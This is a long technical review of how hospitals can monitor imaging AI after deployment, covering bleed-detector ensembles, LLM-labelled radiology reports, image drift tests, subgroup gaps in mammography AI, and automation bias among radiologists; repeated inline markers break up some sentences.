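They tested the monitor on 2,919 stored scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed, using one FDA-cleared detector and one open-source detector. The published counts imply that the FDA-cleared detector found 783 of the bleeds (60%) and wrongly flagged 60 of the other 1,604 scans. Because bleeds are much rarer in most departments, the team resampled the scans to imitate lower prevalences. (At Stanford, 35% of inpatient head CTs showed a bleed, compared with 7% in the emergency department.)

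| Scans with a bleed | Accuracy gain when AI says bleed | False alarms | Accuracy gain when AI says no bleed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the detector's own accuracy. They are based on the assumption that a radiologist who sees a low-confidence warning always reaches the right answer, but no radiologist used the monitor in the study. A false alarm is a warning about a correct result.

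At 5% prevalence, more than half of the detector's positive results are wrong, so warnings about them are valuable. Fang and colleagues consider warnings about negative results a poor tradeoff at this prevalence because false alarms outnumber corrections. The tradeoff looks better when the percentages are converted into numbers of scans.

| Per 10,000 scans, 500 with a bleed | AI says bleed | AI says no bleed |
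|---|---|---|
| AI right | 298 | 9,145 |
| AI wrong | 355 | 202 |
| AI wrong, low-confidence warning | about 110 | about 37 |
| AI right, low-confidence warning | about 14 | about 140 |
| AI wrong, all five networks agree with it | 124 | 44 |

About one in five negative results that trigger a warning is a missed bleed, compared with one in 46 negative results overall. Taking four unnecessary second looks to find one brain haemorrhage seems reasonable, although the radiologist might have found it without the warning.

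The more serious weakness is that about 165 of the 202 missed bleeds trigger no warning. For 44 of them, the monitor's output indicates that the radiologist should be more confident in the wrong answer.

### When the models are wrong together

In the original test set, the detector missed 532 bleeds, and all five networks missed the same 117 of them. If each network had independently missed half of the 532, all five would have missed the same bleed only about 17 times. The networks' errors therefore overlap a great deal, unless each network missed well over half of these bleeds.

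One reason is that some bleeds are hard for any model to see. When every model was wrong, the bleed was usually tiny, or something else closely resembled blood. Blood volume was also the strongest predictor of agreement on scans with a bleed. The monitor is therefore most reassuring about large bleeds, which a radiologist is unlikely to miss anyway.

Shared training data may be another reason. All five networks were trained on the same public collection of scans, and the manufacturer does not disclose whether its detector was too. The team trained the open-source detector on half of the collection and the monitor on the other half. But the two halves came from the same hospitals and labelling process, so a systematic labelling error would affect both.

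A new scanner may also affect different networks in the same way. If a scanner upgrade made small bleeds fainter and all six models began to miss them, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they did not test this.

In their counts, all five networks agreed with the detector on 57% of scans with a bleed and 54% of scans without one, so the overall agreement rate hardly depends on how common bleeds are. But it is a poor measure for detecting a rise in missed bleeds. If sensitivity fell by ten points at 5% prevalence, the detector would miss 50 more bleeds per 10,000 scans. Full agreement would drop by at most 50 scans, which is about one standard deviation of ordinary variation.

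A better measure is the number of scans on which all five networks flag a bleed but the detector does not. That number is normally about 177 per 10,000, with a standard deviation of 13. The networks unanimously flagged 81% of the bleeds that the detector found. If the 50 newly missed bleeds were similar to those, and whatever harmed the detector did not affect the networks, the number would rise by about 40, or three standard deviations.

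To run the monitor, a hospital also needs labelled scans to train five networks for each disease it wants to cover, and the benefit of more training data levelled off only at around 10,000 scans. The monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, so it may need to be checked as well.

### The radiologist's report as the answer

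Flanders and colleagues consider using several image-reading models too expensive, so they compare the detector's output with the radiologist's report. This is difficult because reports are free text, and a phrase such as "no change in the known subdural collection" may or may not mean that there is fresh blood.

The study used 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, all analysed by a commercial detector from Viz.ai. Eight open-source language models and OpenAI's GPT-4o each classified the scans' reports by whether the summary paragraph described acute bleeding. A report counted as positive in the main consensus if at least four of the eight open-source models classified it that way.

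Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports but could not classify 236 because the text was ambiguous or incomplete. On the remaining 1,490, the best model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, was right 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 78%. The smallest model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

These figures understate how well the models read ordinary reports, because the radiologists mostly checked cases where the detector and the consensus disagreed. Those cases include most of the difficult reports and most of the consensus's mistakes, so the consensus's score of 65% especially understates its accuracy.

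The choice of language model affected the detector's apparent performance. Its sensitivity was 53% when the three best models supplied the answers, 51% with GPT-4o alone, 50% with all nine models, and 46% with the main consensus. The published figures imply that the number of bleeds identified in the same set of reports ranged from about 1,700 to about 2,400.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one, partly because the nine-model group agreed more closely with the detector than GPT-4o did, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (0.57 versus 0.52). But the detector is the product under evaluation, so a language model that made the same mistakes as the detector would score highest. It would be better to compare the models with human readings of a random sample of reports.

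They also summarise a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, in which GPT-4o read the reports of 332,809 head CTs from 37 radiology practices. In a manual review of 200 scans, all flagged by the detector, GPT-4o made one error, missing a bleed described in a report. Because the review included no unflagged scans, it provides little evidence of how often GPT-4o wrongly identifies a bleed in the reports of such scans, which is the type of error that distorts the detector's measured sensitivity the most.

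### How a 2% error becomes a 23-point error

Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A language model correctly labels every report of a bleed but also wrongly labels 2% of the other reports as bleeds. It therefore counts 690 bleeds, 190 of them false. The detector flagged 450 of the real bleeds and, by chance, about 10 of the false ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 460 / 690, or 67%.

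In general, if π is the share of scans with a bleed, r and f are the language model's sensitivity and false positive rate, and s and c are the detector's sensitivity and specificity, then

apparent sensitivity = [πrs + (1 − π)f(1 − c)] / [πr + (1 − π)f]

provided that the language model and the detector make their errors independently. When bleeds are rare, the term (1 − π)f can be as large as πr even if f is small.

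A constant error would be tolerable in a monitor, which only has to detect change. But the error may not stay constant.

| Language model's false positives | Detector's true sensitivity | Detector's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 76% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 80% | 59% |
| 3% | 90% | 59% |

If radiologists adopted a new report template and the language model's false positive rate rose from 2% to 3%, the detector's sensitivity would appear to fall by ten points. Switching to a better language model with a 1% rate would make it appear to rise by almost ten points. In the Flanders study, the language models often misread swelling or blood under the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, so a weekend with many minor head injuries could also make sensitivity appear to fall.

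To correct this, a person can check just the reports in which the language model finds a bleed but the detector did not. In the example, this removes nearly all of the distortion and requires reading only about 230 short paragraphs for every 10,000 scans. When the hospital changes its language model, it can also run the old and new models on the same reports for a month.

Checking the text can't correct errors in the report itself. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from images with labels from reports on 650 chest X-rays. Reviewers who looked at the images found fluid around the lungs in 20.9% of cases after settling their disagreements, while those who read the reports found it in only about 14%. Radiologists may leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. They are less likely to leave out a fresh brain haemorrhage, but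 a report is written for another doctor and isn't a complete list of what the scan shows.

The radiologists in the Flanders study could also see the detector's result before they dictated their reports. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 100 bleeds. If radiologists find 18 of those 20 themselves, the reports contain 98 bleeds and the detector's sensitivity appears to be 82%. If its negative results make them less careful and they find only 10, the reports contain 90 bleeds and its sensitivity appears to be 89%, even though it detected the same 80 bleeds in both cases.

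Clinicians' ratings of AI output are another kind of stand-in for confirmed diagnoses. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports that several AI models produced from heart scans over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that clinicians looked at flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. The comments may be more useful than the rate, since 41 of the 140 negative ratings reported that the AI had missed an important finding.

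### Watching the images instead

A hospital can also compare this month's images with those from a period when the AI worked well, which requires no diagnoses or reports. The main studies use chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but the methods would apply equally to head CTs.

CheXstray, which Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft and Stanford present in *CheXstray*, monitors three things. It reads the patient's age, the view and the machine settings from the image headers. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, to detect changes in appearance. It also tracks the AI's own scores. For each measure, a statistical test compares the last 30 days with the reference period, and CheXstray combines the results into one number:

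concordance = Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

where mᵢ is the current similarity on measure i, ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its normal average and standard deviation, and αᵢ is its weight. The weights reflect how closely each measure followed the AI's accuracy in the past. A hospital therefore still needs some labelled images to set up the system, including images that the AI got wrong.

Soin and colleagues tested CheXstray on a year of Spanish X-rays by adding images that the AI was not designed for. When they mixed in side views, the AI's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the concordance fell to about −4. When they used only side views, the AUC fell to 0.75 and the concordance to about −8. But counting the entries in the "view" field of the headers would also have caught this fault. On the unaltered X-rays, the AI's accuracy stayed stable all year, so the study contains no natural decline for CheXstray to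 detect.

FDA researchers used control charts for the same purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinic that sent 100 CT images a day to an AI that expected horizontal slices. For a month, up to 1% of the images were vertical slices, and then the share rose to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart signalled the rise after two days. A three-standard-deviation chart crossed its limit once, on day 37, and then returned to normal.

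The result depended on how the monitor represented the images. An autoencoder, which is trained without labels, recognised only 1.4% of the vertical slices. A network trained on labelled examples of both orientations recognised 98%, so the monitor worked well for a fault its designers had anticipated. It also wrongly flagged 15% of the horizontal slices. At 100 images a day, that is about 15 false flags for every four real ones, so the daily average is useful but the individual flags are not. The study did not measure whether the vertical slices harmed any diagnosis.

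### How many images it takes

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used COVID-19 as a natural experiment. It studied an AI that looked for 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. From early 2020, many X-rays showed a previously uncommon pattern, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. A test that combined image features with the AI's outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay, although the AI's average AUC barely changed.

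The team then simulated smaller changes by adding patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected the change when an extra 5% of the sample were aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% for patients over 65 and an extra 40% for men. With samples of 500 images, the test never came close to detecting an increase in men.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran similar simulations on 130,486 retinal images. Their best method trains a network to tell old images from new ones. If the network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the new images differ from the old ones. They also measured how well a retinopathy AI performed in each group of patients, so the shift detection results can be compared with the AI's performance.

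| Shift towards | Images needed from each period | AI's sensitivity in that group (66% overall) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusably poor images | 150 | not reported |
| White patients | 600 | 54% |
| Lower-quality but usable images | 1,000 | 66% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | up to 1,000 | 82% |
| One sex | more than 30,000 | 66% |

How easily the test detected a shift had little to do with how much the shift affected the AI's accuracy. The test always detected the change in image quality, which did not change sensitivity and lowered specificity by only a point or two. It would also detect an influx of patients with other eye diseases, although the AI finds more of the retinopathy in that group. The shift towards one sex was the hardest to detect, but it would not have lowered sensitivity.

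Stanford recorded 8,935 head CTs in five months of 2024, or roughly 58 a day. At that rate, collecting 150 scans takes three days, 1,000 takes two and a half weeks, and 30,000 takes about 17 months. The numbers for head CTs may differ, but one hospital probably won't be able to detect subtle changes.

### Changed data and worse care

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* treats these as separate statistical questions. One test asks whether the data come from the same distribution as before. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

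M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ and M₁ are the AI's performance before and after. The second test needs correct answers for at least some patients.

The Canadian X-ray data changed with no measured fall in accuracy, but the evidence that the AI still performed as well is limited. An automated program had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may have affected those answers too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

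Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a case with no such doubt. Their chest X-ray AI first turns each image into a list h of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer then computes the scores as Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. Many different lists produce the same scores. If Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

so adding δ to every list changes the data but not a single result. The team made six such changes, and a monitor that watched the image features raised an alarm every time. A monitor that watched the AI's scores never did.

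They also produced the opposite case with two other networks. They shifted every score by a constant amount, which made the stated risks less accurate but left the ranking of patients unchanged. The feature monitor missed all six shifts, while the score monitor caught the four larger ones.

The feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time on 30 ordinary alterations such as blur, noise and rotation, and the score monitor did so 52% of the time. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because some of the alterations did little harm. A hospital could check the scanner settings after a feature alarm and re-read some scans after a score alarm. It would still need routine audits when neither monitor raises an alarm, since a change in what doctors count as disease may not affect the images or the scores.

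### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled scans

Some recent methods go further and estimate how accurate the AI is on new patients without any diagnoses. The simplest kind relies on the AI's own stated risks. If they are well calibrated, their sum is the expected number of bleeds, so

estimated sensitivity = (sum of risks for flagged scans) ÷ (sum of risks for all scans)

Suppose a detector flags 600 of 10,000 scans with an average predicted risk of 75%, and gives the other 9,400 an average of 0.53%. These risks imply 450 bleeds among the flagged scans and 50 among the rest, for an estimated sensitivity of 90%. Now suppose a new scanner makes small bleeds harder to see, and the true risk among the unflagged scans is 1.2%. Those scans contain 113 bleeds, and the true sensitivity is 80%. The estimate is still 90% because the predicted risks haven't changed. Estimating sensitivity this way assumes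 that the detector is still calibrated, which is one of the things a monitor is supposed to check.

Other methods make a different assumption. Some train a second model to predict the AI's errors, which works only if the signs of an error stay the same. Badea and colleagues tried a version of this, but their second model explained just 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. They caution that a better error model might perform well.

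They also tested how well simpler signals predicted harm across their 30 alterations. The shift in the AI's average stated risk best predicted changes in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the actual outcome. Its typical error was less than half that of guessing the average harm. For losses in AUC, however, the same signal was 63% worse than that guess, and the feature monitor did best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm to predict before it chooses a signal. Both main AI models in this study were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the team had set in advance.

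A more promising approach starts from old images with known diagnoses. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays so that they look as if they came from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex. Running the AI on the altered images predicts how much accuracy it would lose. The predicted changes correlated at 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The ranking was less reliable, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49, meaning that about three out of four pairs of shifts were in the right order. Differences between patient groups were harder to predict than differences between scanners.

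This approach assumes that the generated images change only what they are meant to change, and that someone knows which change to simulate. The Grampian researchers, for example, learned of the software upgrade only afterwards.

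## Failures confined to one group of patients: mammography AI on the Emory data

If an AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% in a group that has 5% of a programme's cancers, overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used for London, the programme would need about 2,600 cancers to detect that drop. If it looked at the group alone, it would need about nine, because an AI that normally misses one cancer in ten rarely misses three out of nine. It would have nine from the group after finding about 180 cancers in total. But someone has to know which group to look at, and many groups are much smaller than this one.

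### Two models and six attributes

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, looked for such groups in two data sets. They ran the top-performing model from a 2022 competition on the 54,706 images that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had released for that competition. They also retrained it on 217,672 images from the Emory data, which the FDA team used for its control charts. They compared results by age, race, breast density, X-ray view, scanner and site, where the data set recorded them.

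An Emory image counts as positive if a radiologist rated it suspicious or worse. Radiologists rated 85% of the positives "suspicious" rather than worse, and many such findings turn out to be benign. Sensitivity therefore measures how often the model flagged images that radiologists had rated suspicious or worse, not how often it detected cancer.

| Data | Group | Positive images | Sensitivity | Compared with |
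|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory | Aged 80 or over | 476 | about 57% | 68% overall |
| Emory | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 67 | about 63% | 68% overall |
| Emory | Oblique view | 3,145 | about 64% | about 70% in the other view |
| Emory | Senographe Pristina scanner | 19 | about 26% | 68% overall |
| RSNA | Site 1 | 664 | 47% | 61% at site 2 |
| RSNA | Extremely dense breasts | 25 | 42% | 50% in fatty breasts |

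(The approximate figures follow from the published accuracy and specificity.)

The evidence is strongest for the gaps by age and site. Giving women over 80 their own threshold raised their sensitivity by 4.7 points, which still left it well below average. The site gap is harder to explain, because the model did worse at the site that had supplied more of its training images. Each RSNA machine belongs to one site, so the data can't separate the effect of the machines from that of the patients or staff.

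The scanner result rests on 19 images, of which the model missed about 14. So many misses would rarely happen by chance if the images were independent, but a screening examination usually has four images, so the 19 may come from only a few women. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the small sample explains the result, but a hospital with this scanner would still have reason to check the model's performance.

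The study's significance tests add little evidence. For attributes with two groups, the published p-values match a test that compares only four numbers per group, one from each cross-validation fold. The smallest p-value such a test can give is 0.029, however large the gap between groups, so none of these results could remain significant after a standard correction for testing six attributes.

### What the drift monitor detected

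The team also built a CUSUM chart, which plots the model's overall sensitivity in batches of 1,000 images and does not track each group separately. After 100 normal batches, the simulation raised one group's share of every batch by 30 percentage points. When the extra patients were Pacific Islanders, the chart signalled after one batch, with one false alarm beforehand. When they were women over 80, it took two batches, with four false alarms.

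This shows whether the chart detects an increase in patients from a poorly served group, but not whether it would detect the model getting worse for that group. Pacific Islanders supplied 1% of the positive Emory images, so missing all of those images would have lowered overall sensitivity by less than a percentage point. Detecting a decline for them would require a separate chart, which would gain about one positive image every three batches.

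The alarms were also puzzlingly fast. Based on the sensitivities in the table, the two simulated shifts should lower overall sensitivity by about two and four points. Both drops are smaller than the chart's six-point allowance, so its sum should not have climbed. The resampling may have repeatedly drawn a few positive images that the model happened to miss.

### More false alarms or more missed cancers

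Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, tested an FDA-approved AI for tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) on 4,855 women who remained free of cancer for two years. The odds of a false positive were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. If the AI wrongly flagged 10% of White women, it would wrongly flag about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women. The odds were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties. On a second score, which predicts cancer within a year, the odds of a false positive were 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for women with fatty breasts.

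Because none of these women had cancer, the study can't show which group the AI performs worst for. It may read Asian women's mammograms more accurately, or it may give them lower scores whether or not they have cancer, in which case it would also miss more of their cancers.

Research on chest X-rays makes the second explanation worth checking. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared race groups in 117 models at each of two American hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly by race within either hospital. But at a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The group with the fewest false positives tended to have the most missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding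 for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but they detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

This is the same kind of score shift as in the London example, but between two groups instead of two years. The results don't prove that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, because at the first hospital the test could typically detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08.

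### Studies that found no disparity

*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit's commercial tomosynthesis AI on 163,449 examinations from the same Emory collection and found no significant difference by race, ethnicity or age. The AI flagged 73% of the 1,368 cancers that screening had found. Only 4% of the patients in its training data were Black, so an unbalanced training set doesn't always lead to a measurable gap. Three of the paper's authors work for Lunit.

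This is more reassuring for some groups than for others. The last column below, calculated with the London formula, gives the shortfall from 73% that would be detected four times out of five from each group's cancers.

| Group | Cancers | Detectable shortfall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 653 | 4 points |
| White | 619 | 5 points |
| Asian | 61 | 15 points |
| Hispanic | 27 | 22 points |

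The result is good evidence for Black and White women but nearly none for Hispanic women. Such a column beside every subgroup result would make this difference obvious. *KAISEN* does something similar on synthetic data, dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable in a group of that size.

The Lunit AI did perform clearly worse on some types of cancer, with an AUC of 0.85 for non-invasive cancers and 0.80 for those with calcifications, compared with 0.91 overall. A service can't track recall rates for women with non-invasive cancer, because it learns who they are only after a biopsy.

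Other null results need the same caution. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no difference by age, race or breast density, but it included only 202 patients. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers.

In a larger British study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI widens the gaps between patient groups that already exist with human readers. They simulated AI as a second reader on 306,839 examinations. In every group, the cancer detection rate stayed within a 5% relative margin of ordinary double reading. But the simulation used a second human reader whenever the AI and the first reader disagreed, which would hide many of the AI's own errors.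 The developer's staff also took part in the study.

### Small groups and many groups

In the London calculation, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% required 69 cancers, or about 8,760 women. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up 1% of those screened, the programme has to screen about 876,000 women. That would take 47 years in Grampian and five months across the whole of Britain.

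Combining patient attributes shrinks groups quickly. In an example from *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), 2,689 of 5,000 diabetes patients are women, 620 of those women are over 80, and only six of the 620 are Hispanic.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A programme that tests 50 unaffected groups at the 5% level will get 2.5 false alarms on average and, if the groups are independent, has a 92% chance of at least one. Repeating the tests every quarter would produce an average of ten false alarms a year. The programme could require a p-value below 0.001 for each group, but detecting the ten-point fall would then take about 160 cancers in the group instead of 69.

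False-discovery control, as in the example of 3,000 charts, is a compromise. With the same 10% limit, a single failing group needs a p-value below 0.002 to be flagged, which takes about 144 cancers. If ten groups are failing, each needs a p-value below 0.02, which takes about 91 cancers per group.

Multiple images from the same patient create false alarms that neither correction removes. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. They found a "significant" gap in false positive rates 52% of the time when they treated every image as a separate patient, and 5% of the time when they kept each patient's images together. Comparing the best group with the worst is also misleading, because that gap is above zero even if the AI performs equally well for all groups.

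### Pooling and borrowing strength

Pooling data from several sites provides more cancer cases for evaluating small patient groups, but it can create performance gaps between groups that exist at no single site. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all their patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, although none had one within either hospital. The hospitals served different mixes of patients, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races.

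A health system can avoid this by measuring the gap within each site and then averaging the gaps, but the estimate is less precise. When the team compared patients only within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, the smallest detectable AUC gap rose from about 0.07 to 0.14.

Hierarchical models instead use information from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In the simplest version,

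estimate = w × (the group's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average of all groups)

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

where τ is how much true sensitivity typically varies between groups and v is the sampling variance of the group's own result. The fewer cancers a group has, the larger v is, and the closer the estimate moves to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the average is 90%, τ is five points, and a group has 20 cancers. Then v is about 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0045 and w is 0.36. If the AI works normally for this group, shrinkage reduces the random error from 6.7 points to 2.4. But if the AI finds only 12 of the 20 cancers, shrinkage raises the estimate from 60% to 79%, so a serious failure looks like a moderate one. If the group had 200 cancers and the AI found 60% of them, the estimate would be 65%.

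*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, includes groups with about two students per state. It reports that borrowing heavily from other groups increased the error when a group differed from them.

Better versions borrow selectively. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, estimate performance for older patients with a given skin type from other patients of the same age and other patients with the same skin type. They also check their statistical model on held-out data and recommend returning to the plain estimate if no version fits. Herlihy and colleagues include a separate term for each combination of attributes, so a group with enough data can depart from the pattern. It would be sensible for a monitor to show the plain estimate beside the shrunken one, and for experts to re-read more cases from any group where the two disagree.

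### Recall rates and scores by group

Recall rates are useful even for small groups. Detecting a rise from 6.5% to 12% requires screening 150 women in the group. If the group accounts for 1% of screens, that means screening 15,000 women overall, which would take ten months in Grampian.

Groups can have different recall rates for good reasons, such as age, so it is fairest to compare a group's rate with its own past rate and with human readers' rate for the same women. Comparing the AI's scores between groups can also help. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, the median score was 3 out of 100 on the Philips machine, 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. After adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, the average gap was about ten points. Radiologists had found cancer about as often on the Philips machine as on the others, so healthier patients were unlikely to explain the gap.

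Scanner and technique deserve as much attention as demography. In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance*, differences in how staff took the image were associated with changes in sensitivity of up to ten points. Groups defined by scanner and technique are also easier to monitor, because image headers usually record the machine and its settings, and a hospital can set a separate threshold for a machine without knowing anything about the patient.

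### Groups nobody named in advance

An algorithm can search for failing groups that aren't defined by recorded attributes. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) with a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They described each test image by the model's prediction and by numerical features from two neural networks, then used a clustering algorithm to sort similar images into 15 groups. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded attributes.

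The range is wider partly because of how the images were grouped. In one group, the only one with a significantly different AUC, the model flagged almost every image, which gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Sorting images partly by the model's output tends to create such groups even if the model performs equally well for all kinds of patients.

In another pair of groups, most patients had tubes or other devices, but sensitivity was 39% in one group and 15% in the other, and none of the recorded attributes explained the difference. A radiologist would have to look at the images to work out what the patients in each group have in common. A hospital should also confirm any discovered group on new patients, because a search through enough groupings will find one that did badly by chance.

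A hospital can first test whether any failing group exists, which takes less data than finding the group. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) describes such a test for models that output risks. It checks whether the predicted risk is off by more than a chosen tolerance for some patients. An alarm doesn't identify those patients, so the hospital can't use it to decide whose care to change.

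Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The method in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) checks many groups at once and runs about 100 times faster than the next fastest detectors, but it can't make up for the missing cancer cases.

### Missing and unreliable ethnicity records

Emory's records lack ethnicity for 14% of the examinations in the Lunit study. The women of unknown ethnicity had 110 cancers, four times as many as the women recorded as Hispanic. In the British study by Oberije and colleagues, only one of three centres supplied ethnicity, and it was missing from 17% of that centre's records. The researchers merged Black, Asian, mixed and other women into a "non-White" group. Black women made up 30% of this group, so a 30-point fall in sensitivity for them alone would lower the group's sensitivity by about nine points if cancer were equally common throughout the group.

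Recording patients in the wrong group also hides failures. Suppose sensitivity is 60% in one group and 90% elsewhere, but 30% of the cancers recorded under the first group belong to women from other groups. The first group's measured sensitivity is then 69%.

A monitor should treat patients whose race or ethnicity is unknown as a separate group. In the British study of AI as a second reader, women with unspecified ethnicity had one of the largest shortfalls, with sensitivity 6.0 points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm. But this group had only 83 cancers, and the confidence interval included zero. Manufacturers provide information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices, according to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite.

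### Harmed from the start or later

A control chart won't reveal that an AI has performed poorly for one group since the first day, because the poor results become the chart's baseline. Finding such a failure requires comparing the AI's results for that group with its results for other groups, with human readers' results on the same women, or with a fixed minimum. Comparing groups with each other won't reveal a fall of ten points in every group, because the gaps between them stay the same.

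In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues describe both kinds of failure. They trained models on 2013 data from American veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then tracked the models' performance on 1.57 million operations over the next decade. At the start, sensitivity was 14 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model, though the AUCs did not differ significantly. Women had fewer of these complications, so using the same threshold for both sexes probably explains part of the gap.

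Some gaps also changed over the following years. The team adjusted the models whenever their overall calibration slipped, which happened six times for readmission. The adjustments restored fairness in some cases and widened gaps in others. The study tested many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, so individual changes may be due to chance. But an update that improves the average can still harm a group, so a hospital should compare the groups again and restart each group's chart after every update.

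## Errors the AI induces in clinicians: mammogram readers and colonoscopists

Clinicians who use an AI can start to make more mistakes even if the AI has not changed. One cause is automation bias, which does harm only when the AI is wrong. It can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or overlook a tumour that the AI did not mark. Another cause is deskilling, in which clinicians who have used AI for a long time get worse at working without it. This matters most when the AI is unavailable.

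### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale while the screen showed a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
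|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, even for the five veterans, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But these percentages can't be applied directly to a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The radiologists also had to give the exact category, and some mistakes on this scale, such as "benign" instead of "negative", make no difference to the patient. The table also compares different mammograms, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without the AI.

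A newer British experiment avoids several of these problems by using a real product, Lunit's AI, and having the same people read the same cases twice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS screening programme on 60 cases, first without the AI and then with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) without the AI, but only 39% (five or six) with it. Readers also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI, with eye-tracking recording 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

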